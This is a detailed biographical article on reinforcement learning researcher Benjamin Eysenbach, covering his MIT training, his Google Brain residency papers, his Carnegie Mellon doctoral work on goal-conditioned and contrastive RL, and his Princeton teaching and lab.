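# Benjamin Eysenbach: career and research, from MIT and Google Brain to Princeton

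## From MIT to the Google Brain residency, 2013–2018

Benjamin Eysenbach is an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton University. He designs algorithms for reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good outcomes. Much of his work aims to reduce the human supervision this requires. He came to RL through a mathematics degree at MIT, undergraduate research in computer vision and a year at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research teams.

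*Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty* (Schwarz, 2024), Princeton's announcement of his appointment, uses the example of a robot asked to clean a bedroom. The state describes the robot's situation at one moment: where the clothes lie, whether the bed is made, how the robot's arm is bent. An action is what the robot does next, such as closing its gripper on a shirt. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A person usually defines the reward, a number that rates the robot's last step, perhaps one point for each shirt that lands in the hamper. The robot gets no reward for crossing the room, even though it must do so to collect the shirts on the other side. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to score how well an action serves the robot's task in the long run, and they adjust the policy toward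 actions with high scores.

In this example, people have to write the reward and mess up the room again before each new attempt. Eysenbach's two papers from his year at Google Brain address one task each.

### Mathematics and computer vision at MIT

Eysenbach studied at MIT from 2013 to 2017. His Princeton faculty profile and his homepage both give his degree as mathematics. TalkRL, a podcast that interviewed him when he was a doctoral student, gives it as "math and computer science", which may describe his coursework rather than his degree. His teaching page lists him as a teaching assistant for Math for Computer Science in spring 2015 and Introduction to Inference in fall 2016. The second course is closer to his later research, which draws heavily on probabilistic inference.

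The Hertz Foundation, which later supported his doctorate, says in its biography *Benjamin Eysenbach, PhD* that he was also a member of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa. It also says that MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave him its annual award for the outstanding undergraduate research project in artificial intelligence. He won it for work in computer vision, on software that interprets images and videos.

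In *Who is Mistaken?*, a paper from his last full year as an undergraduate, Eysenbach, Vondrick and Torralba (2016) asked whether software could look at a short picture story and pick out the character who believes something untrue. In one story, a woman is about to sit down on a chair that someone has just pulled away. The researchers first tried real footage, such as suspense movies, but the beliefs in it were so complicated that labeling them on a large scale cost too much. So they paid online workers to build eight-frame stories out of clip art. Other workers wrote a yes-or-no question about each frame, then gave the true answer and the answer each character would give. A character whose answer differed from the true one counted as mistaken. This produced 1,496 stories, of which 1,213 passed the quality checks. Two annotators agreed on whether a character was mistaken only 72% of the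 time, and the experiments used only the clear cases.

The software processed each story once per character, centering every frame on that character's head and flipping the picture so that the character always faced left. An existing image-recognition network turned the frames into numbers, and a simple classifier combined seven frames at a time. It identified who was mistaken 64.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and when they were mistaken 67.5% of the time. Both results were modest and only slightly above the baselines. A classifier given only the clip-art character's identity got 61.1% on "who", and one given only whether the character was in the frame got 66.1% on "when". A better sign that the model had learned something about belief was that training it on characters facing the wrong way reduced its accuracy on the combined task from 66.6% to 54.5%, so the direction the characters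 faced evidently mattered.

Computer vision left Eysenbach somewhat frustrated. A vision system can tell you that it looks like rain, he told Schwarz, "but not whether you should wear a raincoat." At Google, after graduating, he found that reinforcement learning (RL) dealt with the question of what to do.

### The residency year

Eysenbach was almost certainly a resident in the Google Brain Residency, a twelve-month program for people starting out in deep learning research, from July 2017 until about June 2018. Footnotes in two papers, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), *Leave no Trace*, from November 2017, and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), *Diversity is All You Need*, from February 2018, credit the work to the residency, which Google had begun to call the Google AI Residency by the time of the second paper. Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, welcomed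 a second class of 35 residents the week of July 10, 2017. Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018) lists "Leave No Trace" among that class's achievements and dates the next class's arrival to June 2018. Eysenbach started his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University later that year.

Residents worked in Mountain View, California, alongside the team's scientists and engineers, according to Google Research's *Google Brain Residency*. They read the literature, designed experiments, ran them on Google's computers and published the results. In *my year at brain*, Raffel, who was in the first group of residents, repeats a comparison of the residency to a year of a PhD spent at Brain instead of a university. For a newcomer, it might be like the first year without the coursework. Eysenbach wrote both of his residency papers with Julian Ibarz of Google Brain and Sergey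 Levine of UC Berkeley and Google Brain, who later became one of his doctoral advisers.

### "Leave No Trace": learning to undo

Most RL algorithms assume that the environment is reset before every attempt. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, a person has to put everything back. If the robot knocks its target off the table, learning stops until that person arrives. Eysenbach, Shixiang Gu, Ibarz and Levine proposed that the agent should learn to reset the environment itself.

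Their agent trains two policies. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the ordinary task reward. When the attempt ends, the reset policy takes over and tries to bring the agent back to where it began. Its reward is high in states that resemble the start, which for a running robot means standing upright near the origin. Each policy has its own critic, and the reset critic does a second job. Before the agent carries out an action that the forward policy has proposed, the algorithm checks the reset critic's score for it and allows the action only if

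Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where s is the state, a is the action and Q_min is a threshold that the researcher sets. If the score is too low, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes control at once. Eysenbach and colleagues named this an early abort. The simplest case is a reset reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 for anything else. The score is then the probability that the agent can get back, and a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that it has less than a 40% chance of undoing. As the reset policy improves, scores rise over more of the environment and the agent can roam further.

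Critics are unreliable in states they have never encountered, and those are the dangerous ones. The researchers therefore trained 20 critics from different random starting points, and in most experiments the algorithm aborted if any critic's score fell below the threshold. With a single critic, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many manual resets. As a fallback, the algorithm signals for a manual reset if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

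The group tested this on five simulated tasks. In three of them, the agent could do something irreversible. It could push a puck out of reach in one task and run off a cliff in the other two, which used a cheetah-like body and a walking one. On the puck task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard practice, which resets after every attempt, but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. On the cheetah's cliff task, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as standard practice and reached a substantially higher reward, apparently because the agent no longer spent exploration time stuck below the cliff. Allowing four reset attempts on the puck task instead of one cut manual resets by another factor of 2.5, while lowering the reward by less than a quarter.

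The other two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, were fully reversible, and in both the reset policy helped the agent learn. An agent that never reset caught the ball once and kept it in the cup to collect the maximum reward, so it got no further practice at catching. For the peg, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the forward policy pulled the peg out and the reset policy put it back. Early aborts at first kept the peg close to the hole, where insertion is easy, then let it move further away as the reset policy improved. An agent that practiced only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never solved the task.

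"Safe" in this work has the narrow meaning of reversible. The agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset, so training includes its first falls off the cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues also pointed out that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of its workspace or broken a wine glass. The reset reward defines what counts as being back at the start, so damage it does not measure will not trigger an abort. The method also assumes that at least one of the best outcomes allows a return to the start, which rules out tasks such as cracking an egg. The experiments were small, with five random seeds each, and the medians covered only the runs that solved the task, which makes the results look slightly better. They all ran in simulation, where software can read directly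 whether the agent is back at the start, but a real robot would have to work that out from noisy sensors.

### "Diversity Is All You Need": practice without a reward

"Leave No Trace" saved people from resetting the robot but required them to write two reward functions. The second residency paper, "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN), written with Abhishek Gupta of UC Berkeley, Ibarz and Levine, introduced a method that needed no written reward for a first phase of training.

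At the start of each episode the algorithm draws a code z, say a number from 1 to 50, and the policy keeps that code until the episode ends. The behavior that the policy produces for a given code is a skill. A second network, a classifier, sees only the state and guesses which code is in use. Training improves the classifier's guesses and, at the same time, pushes the policy toward states where the guesses come out right. The two networks pull in the same direction, unlike those in adversarial training schemes, and this avoids much of the instability such schemes suffer from. The policy's reward at each step is

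log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct code given state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02. If the classifier is 90% confident in the right code, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.02 = ln 45, or about 3.8. If the state contains no information about the code and the classifier can only guess, q is also 0.02 and the reward is 0. The maximum reward, when the classifier is certain, is ln 50, or about 3.9, so a skill it already recognizes can gain little more. The second term is the same for every skill, but without it the reward could never be positive, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible.

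This reward is one part of a larger objective that Eysenbach and colleagues wrote in two equivalent ways:

I(S; Z) + H[A|S] − I(A; Z|S) = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S, Z]

I(S; Z) is the mutual information between states and skills, a measure of how much seeing the state reveals about the code. H stands for entropy, a measure of randomness. On the right-hand side, H[Z] is largest when all codes are equally likely, so the researchers fixed it that way. The term −H[Z|S] is higher when the code is easier to infer from the state, which is what the classifier reward encourages. The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Without it, two skills could be perfectly distinguishable while only a millimeter apart. If both also have to act randomly, they will wander into the same states unless they start far apart. The researchers subtract I(A; Z|S) on the left so that skills differ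 in the states they reach and not merely in their actions, because an observer cannot tell how hard a robot is gripping a cup that does not move.

Eysenbach's method kept the odds of each code fixed. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned those odds, so the skills that were already distinct came up more often and got most of the practice. When Eysenbach and his coauthors let their own method learn the odds, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

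They then ran DIAYN on simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop both ways and dive. Some of these skills scored well on the standard benchmark for moving forward, although the agent had never received that benchmark's reward. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curves, but no skill took it in a straight line, and none beat the score of about 1,000 that it gets for doing nothing.

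The skills could also be reused for other tasks. A higher-level controller that chose a skill every 10 steps got the cheetah over a row of hurdles, and one that chose every 100 steps steered the ant through a series of waypoints. Both outperformed the standard algorithms the group tested. Results on the ant task improved further when the group added a little human guidance by restricting the classifier to the body's center of mass. Given a recording of an expert, the method could pick the matching skill for standing upright, flipping and a faceplant, but not for a handstand. Starting from the best skill also sped up ordinary training on the benchmark tasks. That comparison leaves out the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a reward need not be counted. On a real robot, such practice would take time and effort, as "Leave No Trace" had argued a few months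 earlier.

### What such skills can guarantee

Eysenbach returned twice to the question of whether diversity really is all an agent needs. He first did so during his doctorate, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), a theoretical paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. The paper examines in what sense skills found by maximizing mutual information are the right preparation for a task not yet specified.

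They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. These fractions sum to 1. The points that an environment allows form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner corresponds to a best policy, and every corner is best for some reward. The ideal set of skills would therefore include one at each corner.

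Maximizing mutual information puts skills at corners, so each one is the best answer to some task, but it does not reach every corner. The mutual information equals the average distance between the skills and their mean, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the maximum, every skill in use is the same distance from the mean. With |S| states, the position of the mean has |S| − 1 free numbers and the common distance adds one more, while each skill imposes one equation. So, barring special coincidences in the geometry, the method finds at most |S| distinct skills, and sometimes fewer, and adding more codes yields duplicates. The corners can number up to |A| to the power |S|, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the method finds at most ten skills, while there can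 be as many as 1,048,576 corners.

The same paper also has a positive result about the mean of the skills, which is as close as possible to the policy furthest from it. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this makes the mean the best starting point for adapting to the worst reward an adversary could pick. The proof measures the difficulty of adapting by how far the agent must shift the distribution of states it visits. It assumes the agent can change that distribution directly, but no one has built a learner that can. Real algorithms adjust a network's weights, and the states the agent visits change as a result. Eysenbach and colleagues conceded that their model of adaptation was "somewhat unrealistic".

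By the time of his second examination, Eysenbach was at Princeton, and a rival method, METRA, had outperformed the DIAYN family. Park and colleagues, who published METRA in 2024, argued that mutual information rewards skills for being distinguishable but does not particularly encourage them to cover more of the state space. They replaced it with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the distance between states. METRA learns a map φ from states to points in a latent space, treats the code z as a direction in that space, and rewards the agent for moving in that direction. The reward for going from state s to state s′ is the inner product of φ(s′) − φ(s) and z.

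In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), a paper from Eysenbach's group that the Princeton RL Lab lists under ICLR 2025, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued that METRA still relies on mutual information. They showed that training φ in METRA approximately maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. One part of that bound pulls a movement toward its own code, and the other pushes it away from random codes. METRA trains its policy with only the first part. On this reading, the dropped part had been discouraging exploration.

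From this analysis, Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which trains φ directly on the bound and leaves out the Wasserstein distance. Across six simulated control tasks it performed roughly on par with METRA, and both beat older methods, including DIAYN, in most settings. But when they put the second part back, so that the policy maximized mutual information alone as in the earlier methods, the ant failed to discover skills. Replacing the inner product with other common ways of comparing states also ruined performance. The 2018 objective therefore still works as the basis for learning φ, but the policy needs a different one. When they wrote, it was still unclear whether the newer method would work in environments with many objects, hidden information and chance events.

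## Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and research at Google, 2018–2023

Eysenbach began his doctorate in Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department in 2018. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon and Sergey Levine, his coauthor from the residency. His homepage lists funding from the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship and the Hertz Fellowship he received in 2019. He also kept working at Google. His main papers from 2019 to 2022 list both Carnegie Mellon and Google as his affiliations, and *Ben Eysenbach, CMU*, a 2023 podcast by the AI company Imbue, describes him as a student researcher at Google Brain.

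He was head teaching assistant for Carnegie Mellon's deep RL course in fall 2019 and fall 2020, and he co-founded a workshop on exploration in RL at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to the notes for TalkRL's *Ben Eysenbach schools us on human supervision, SORB, DIAYN, techniques for exploration*. ML Anthology's publication index, *Eysenbach, Benjamin*, lists five of his NeurIPS papers from 2022 alone, not counting workshops.

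### Showing the outcome instead of writing a reward

In his 2023 thesis, *Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach addressed two problems: how people can tell an agent what they want without writing a reward function, and how the agent can then work out how to achieve it. A car detector learns what to detect from its training data, and the same training objective would work for airplanes. In RL, by contrast, a reward function usually defines the task, and writing one takes time and technical skill. Eysenbach wanted people to define RL tasks with data too. In Schwarz's example, you would get a robot to set the dining table by showing it a picture of the table as you want it.

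This is goal-conditioned RL, in which the agent is given a target state and learns to reach it. The policy's input is the desired outcome itself, whereas in "Diversity Is All You Need" nobody could tell what a skill's code meant until the agent had learned it. Goal-conditioned RL can also be self-supervised, with the agent learning from its own experience, because every state it reaches, even by accident, is an example of how to get there. Eysenbach's five-word summary of his thesis was "A foundation for self-supervised RL", according to a viewer's notes on the defense (mnazaal, *Ben Eysenbach Thesis Defense*).

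### "Search on the Replay Buffer": waypoints from memory

Goal-conditioned policies could reach nearby goals but tended to fail at distant ones. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) addressed this by adding a route planner. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the goal. The best total reward from one state to another is then minus the number of steps on the shortest path, so the critic, which predicts total reward, also estimates distance.

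The replay buffer stores the past experience from which the agent trains. The method turns its states into the nodes of a graph, connects two of them if their estimated distance is below a cutoff, and labels the connection with that distance. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, finds a route to the goal, and the policy heads for the first waypoint on it. A single bad estimate can ruin the route. If the critic's estimate makes two distant rooms appear adjacent, the search will plan a route through the wall, so the researchers averaged or otherwise combined the estimates of several critics.

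In simulated houses seen through camera images, the method reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success of earlier methods fell quickly with distance. The group then trained the agent on 100 houses and tested it on 22 new ones, where it reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. Without the search, it reached less than 20% at 10 steps and almost none at 20. The method needed 1,000 observations from each new house to build the graph, as well as an outside signal that the agent had arrived, which in the houses meant coming within a meter of the goal.

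### "C-Learning": telling the future from chance

If positions are continuous and there is any randomness, the chance of landing exactly on the goal state is zero, so a critic that correctly predicts a reward for exact arrival would output zero everywhere. A common remedy, hindsight relabeling, treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), which appeared at ICLR in 2021, showed that the critic's outputs under relabeling are neither expected rewards nor probability densities, which left it unclear what they measured.

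The researchers asked instead which states will follow an action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. With γ = 0.99, it stops after 100 steps on average. Then p(g|s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state g when it stops, or the probability density if states are continuous. This is the discounted chance of reaching g, which gives more weight to arriving soon.

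Estimating such a quantity directly is hard, so they trained a classifier. It receives s, a and one more state g, and judges whether g really came later or was drawn at random. If C is the probability it assigns to "later", then for a perfect classifier Bayes' rule gives

C / (1 − C) = p(g|s, a) / p(g)

where p(g) is how often g turns up among the random draws. A classifier that is 75% sure has found a state that is three times as likely as usual after this action.

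The simplest version needs data collected by the current policy. To reuse experience from older policies, the researchers added temporal-difference learning, which trains a critic to match its own estimate from one step later. The next state counts as a positive example, meaning a true future state, with weight 1 − γ. A random state counts as both a negative example and a positive one, and its positive weight depends on the classifier's estimate of how likely that state is from the next step onward.

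On a small navigation problem, Q-learning with hindsight relabeling, the standard alternative, had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning when the data came from the policy under study. With data from a different policy, C-learning's advantage fell to 14%. The theory also predicted that the best share of random goals for the older method would be (1 + γ)/2, and the experiments came very close to that value. In simulation, C-learning matched the best earlier methods on simpler robot tasks and clearly beat them at manipulating objects with a Sawyer robot arm. A hybrid of the two versions worked even better for pushing and for opening a drawer.

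### "Replacing Rewards with Examples": more than one picture

A single goal image specifies the whole scene, including where every chair stands, even if the user cares only about the plates. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov let the user supply many examples of success instead. The examples show only final states, so the user doesn't have to demonstrate how to reach them and can, for instance, use two hands to arrange a scene for a robot with one.

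Earlier methods typically learned a reward function from the examples and then ran ordinary RL on it. Eysenbach and colleagues skipped the reward function and trained a classifier to predict future success directly. Its odds, C/(1 − C), satisfy

odds now = (1 − γ) × p(solved|s) + γ × expected odds at the next step

The training procedure uses the success examples in place of p(solved|s), the unknown probability that state s already solves the task.

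The group gave each method 200 success states for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. Only the group's own method made any progress on several of them, including picking an object out of a bin and hammering a nail. The closest competitor, SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. In a test with camera images, the size of the target object changed from one attempt to the next, so the agent could never reproduce an example exactly, but it still learned to reach the object. Every method, including the new one, struggled with image versions of the harder tasks.

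A person tidying up may put most objects on a shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. Because the examples don't record how often the person tried each option, it is impossible to tell from them whether high shelves are better or only suit people. The method assumes that the person visits states about as often as the robot does. Eysenbach and his coauthors acknowledged that this assumption is often false, and also analyzed a version that guards against the worst case.

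### Contrastive RL

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) connected this line of work to contrastive learning, a popular way of training networks to represent images and text. Contrastive methods give similar representations to things that belong together and different ones to things that don't. The paper treats an action and the states that follow it as belonging together.

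The critic consists of two networks. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a list of numbers. The second, ψ, turns a possible goal g into a list of the same length. The score is their inner product:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g)

For a positive example, the algorithm picks a state and action from past experience, draws a random number of steps as in the stopping procedure above, and takes the state that many steps later in the same episode. For a negative example, it takes a future state belonging to some other, randomly chosen state and action. Training maximizes

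log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where g⁺ is the positive example, g⁻ is the negative one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score into a probability. The algorithm gets most of its negatives for free. In a batch of 256 positive pairs, it can score every action against every future state, which adds 65,280 mismatched pairs.

To find the best possible score, fix s, a and g. This g turns up as a positive with probability p(g|s, a) and as a negative with probability p(g), so on average it contributes

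p(g|s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f))

The derivative with respect to f is p(g|s, a)(1 − σ(f)) − p(g)σ(f). It is zero when σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) = p(g|s, a)/p(g). The left-hand side equals eᶠ, so the optimal score is

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g|s, a) / p(g)]

The policy chooses the action with the highest score. Since the goal's base rate, p(g), is the same for every action and the logarithm rises with its argument, this is also the action with the highest discounted chance of reaching the goal. Suppose one action gives a chance of 0.06 and another 0.02, and the base rate is 0.01. Their scores are ln 6, about 1.79, and ln 2, about 0.69. With a base rate of 0.001, both scores would rise by ln 10, and the first would still be higher by ln 3. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to estimate the base rate, which is hard to do when the goal is something like an image.

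This corresponds to a reward function that nobody has to write. If the reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g, the expected discounted sum of rewards is exactly p(g|s, a).

The experience comes from an agent that was pursuing many different goals, so the 0.06 chance assumes that the agent takes the action and then carries on as it usually has, rather than heading for g. Choosing the better action improves the policy, the improved policy collects new data, and the cycle repeats. To prove that this works, Eysenbach and colleagues assumed a perfect critic and a finite set of states and actions. They also added a filter that discards a stretch of experience if its probability would have been very different had the agent been aiming for the state it ended up in. Even then, each round may lower the expected total reward by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the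 filter's tolerance. That total cannot exceed 1, so at γ = 0.99 the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. In practice the filter sometimes hurt performance, and the main experiments left it out.

### How well it worked

The researchers compared contrastive RL with three other approaches on simulated reaching, pushing, bin-picking and navigation tasks, with five random seeds each. One baseline combined a standard actor-critic algorithm with hindsight relabeling. Another, goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, imitated past actions that had led to the desired state. The third fitted an explicit model of the distribution of future states.

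When the agent could read positions directly, only contrastive RL solved the bin-picking task, and it also did best at pushing. The explicit model did best in a maze for a four-legged ant robot, probably because the goal there was just a pair of coordinates. With camera images, only contrastive RL made any progress on pushing or bin picking with the Sawyer arm, though it succeeded less than half the time. The actor-critic baseline still did worse than contrastive RL when given standard techniques for learning from images, such as training on altered copies of each image.

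Contrastive RL in this form dropped the temporal-difference learning that C-learning had used. That made it much simpler, but C-learning still performed better on three tasks. A combination of the two was consistently among the best methods.

The group also tested learning from a fixed dataset alone, using the ant mazes in the public benchmark D4RL. For this they added a term that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data, and took the lowest score from several critics. The table gives results out of 100 for the version with five critics. TD3+BC and IQL are more complex methods that use temporal-difference learning.

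| Maze and dataset | Behavioral cloning with goals | TD3+BC | IQL | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Small, diverse | 60.9 | 71.4 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 10.6 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 3.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 54.1 |

Contrastive RL came first in five of the six. Its lead over IQL in the medium mazes is too small to mean much, but in the large ones it is 7 to 9 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because IQL did not relabel goals, which contrastive RL depends on. The scores for the other methods came from earlier papers.

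As of 2022, the method applied only to tasks that can be expressed as a goal state, and extending it to arbitrary rewards was an open question. Distant goals also remained difficult. According to mnazaal's notes on his 2023 defense, Eysenbach presented the graph search from 2019 as the solution for distant goals, now with distances taken from the contrastive representations.

### A proof about robustness

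The defense also covered robustness, the subject of *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), which Eysenbach wrote with Levine and which appeared at ICLR in 2022. Maximum entropy RL adds a bonus for acting randomly to the ordinary reward, as "Diversity Is All You Need" had done. The paper proves that a policy that does well on a suitable maximum entropy objective is guaranteed a minimum level of reward even if an adversary makes limited changes to the rewards or to how the environment responds to actions. For changes in the environment's responses, the objective must also use the logarithm of the reward and add a bonus for unpredictable next states. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any collection of possible rewards, some single reward makes maximum entropy RL produce the best worst-case policy. However,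 the proof constructs this reward from that policy, so finding the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first.

### Views at the end of the doctorate

In the 2023 interview with Imbue, Eysenbach said that language models had more in common with his own work than it might seem. They learn by maximizing the probability of the next token, roughly a piece of a word, and he treated RL as predicting and maximizing probabilities too. He was particularly interested in describing tasks in words. OpenAI's CLIP model had already used contrastive learning to link images to text, and his own method used it to link actions to future states. He thought it should be possible to combine the two and tell an agent what to do without showing it a picture, but this was still a plan.

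He also wanted researchers to put more effort into applying existing methods to real problems. He said papers should be judged less on whether the algorithm is new and more on "did you actually solve some interesting problem?" That standard is demanding for his own work of the period, since the experiments in all four of his goal-reaching and example-based papers described here ran in simulation.

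## Princeton since 2023: appointment, research group and honors

Eysenbach joined Princeton's computer science department as an assistant professor in September 2023, directly after his doctorate. The department announced the appointment in June 2024, and he still held that rank in July 2026. He is also affiliated with the university's cognitive science program, its language initiative and its initiative on natural and artificial minds. In fall 2024 his homepage listed only the first two.

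### Teaching

His first course, in fall 2023, was a graduate seminar, COS 597R. Courses usually teach RL through control theory and optimization. Eysenbach (2023) explained to prospective students in *Inference in Action* that this one would treat RL as probabilistic inference, which means working out what is likely given what you know.

If one action leads to a goal 6% of the time and another 2%, an optimizer picks the first. With inference, you assume the agent reached the goal and ask which action it probably took. If the agent tries both equally often, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the first action at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75%. This makes choosing an action a prediction problem, so methods from other parts of machine learning, such as contrastive learning, can help solve it. But an agent that copied those odds would take the worse action a quarter of the time, while an optimizer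 would always take the better one. Eysenbach and three coauthors examined this kind of failure in a 2022 paper, *Imitating Past Successes Can Be Very Suboptimal*.

The seminar combined lectures with discussions of recent papers. It was mainly for doctoral students, but anyone who had excelled in Princeton's introductory machine learning course could enroll. Eysenbach taught it again in fall 2025.

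In spring 2024 he and Mengdi Wang, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, created and taught COS 435, an introduction to RL. The computer science department had not offered the subject for several years, he told Schwarz. Before the course ran again in spring 2025, his group released JaxGCRL, software that can train an agent at a million steps per minute on one graphics processor (GPU). Eysenbach expected tools like this to change how people teach RL, because students could run several experiments in a free online notebook before its 90-minute limit and would spend less time waiting or fixing software installations.

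He also offered an undergraduate seminar on unsupervised RL in fall 2024. It was an "independent work" seminar, in which Princeton juniors and seniors each carry out their own research project.

The engineering school commended him for the graduate seminar both times he taught it, based on students' overall course ratings (Princeton Engineering, *Faculty commended for outstanding teaching*, 2024 and 2026). He also received an Excellence in Teaching Award, which comes directly from students, for the spring 2025 introductory course (Princeton Engineering, *Annual teaching awards recognize passion, dedication and lasting impact*, 2026). All three honors reflect what students thought of the courses, not necessarily how much they learned.

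He gave two conference tutorials in summer 2025. The first, at the RL conference RLDM in June, covered self-supervised RL and intrinsic motivation, the study of agents that act out of something like curiosity rather than for an outside reward. The second, at ICML in July, also covered generative AI. He gave it with Amy Zhang, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works on RL and representation learning.

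### The Princeton Reinforcement Learning Lab

Eysenbach runs the Princeton Reinforcement Learning Lab, which works on "effective and principled" RL algorithms. The lab analyzes existing methods, builds new ones, applies them to new problems and studies what happens at larger scale. Its main focus is self-supervised RL, including agents that set their own goals and collect their own data. In 2024 Eysenbach told Schwarz that the long-term ambition was algorithms that can "discover how to do everything and build anything". The lab publishes its code.

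The hiring page gives a more concrete idea of where he wants to go. For postdoctoral researchers, Eysenbach, in *hiring*, lists three topics:

- large-scale unsupervised RL;
- links between unsupervised RL and neuroscience, for example between contrastive representations and grid cells, the brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around;
- applications of RL to synthesis problems in science and engineering.

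He especially wants applicants who have combined neuroscience with RL, applied RL or planning to science, or trained models on many GPUs. Princeton undergraduates can ask to join after taking one of his RL courses, and visiting students and recent graduates can apply through a form. He encourages people from historically underrepresented groups to write to him even if they feel unqualified, because students from overrepresented groups are much more likely to apply. In fall 2024 he was looking for one or two doctoral students, one or two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a "predoc", someone who does research before starting a doctorate.

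### Who belongs to the group

The lab's publication list doesn't reliably show who belongs to the lab, because it includes papers with coauthors from other institutions. Only three of the six papers it lists for ICLR 2025 have exclusively Princeton authors. Eysenbach was the only Princeton author among the seven on the JaxGCRL paper. OGBench, a set of standard tests for goal-conditioned RL, had three authors at UC Berkeley and Eysenbach as the fourth.

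Three of his regular coauthors are his doctoral students. Chongyi Zheng, who co-led *Can a MISL Fly?*, came to Princeton after a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon under Salakhutdinov. Raj Ghugare came from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and had already written a 2023 ICLR paper with Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov. He works on simpler algorithms that scale well, and he has been a teaching assistant for both the graduate seminar and the introductory course. Mahsa Bastankhah, in the electrical and computer engineering department, previously designed learning algorithms for decentralized financial markets and now studies how agents explore an unknown environment and what they should pay attention to in it.

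Catherine Ji is also at Princeton, though the Princeton RL Lab doesn't name her adviser. She co-led a paper with Vivek Myers on whether an agent trained to reach nearby goals can reach distant ones, and worked with Ghugare on BuilderBench, a benchmark for agents that learn by exploring. A Princeton affiliation on a paper with Eysenbach isn't enough to identify a student's adviser. Kathryn Wantlin, for example, led a paper on imitation with Zheng and Eysenbach but has a profile on the website of a different Princeton lab.

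Grace Liu led *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, one of the group's best-known exploration papers, but she was not formally Eysenbach's student. Liu says her advisers during her bachelor's and master's degrees at Princeton were Tom Griffiths and Gabe Vecchi. She is now a doctoral student under Aarti Singh at Carnegie Mellon and still works closely with Eysenbach.

Michał Bortkiewicz was a visitor in Eysenbach's lab from June 2025 to June 2026, according to his CV. His doctoral advisers at the Warsaw University of Technology were Tomasz Trzciński and Piotr Miłoś. He led the JaxGCRL project before the visit and coauthored the paper on very deep networks that won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025. Myers is an outside coauthor from UC Berkeley.

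The group also takes on students for shorter projects. In 2025 Ghugare mentored Jin Schofield, a Princeton undergraduate, and Ahmed Turkman, a master's student at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa. Turkman led a workshop paper on reaching goals without supervision, which the group presented at NeurIPS that December.

### Collaborators

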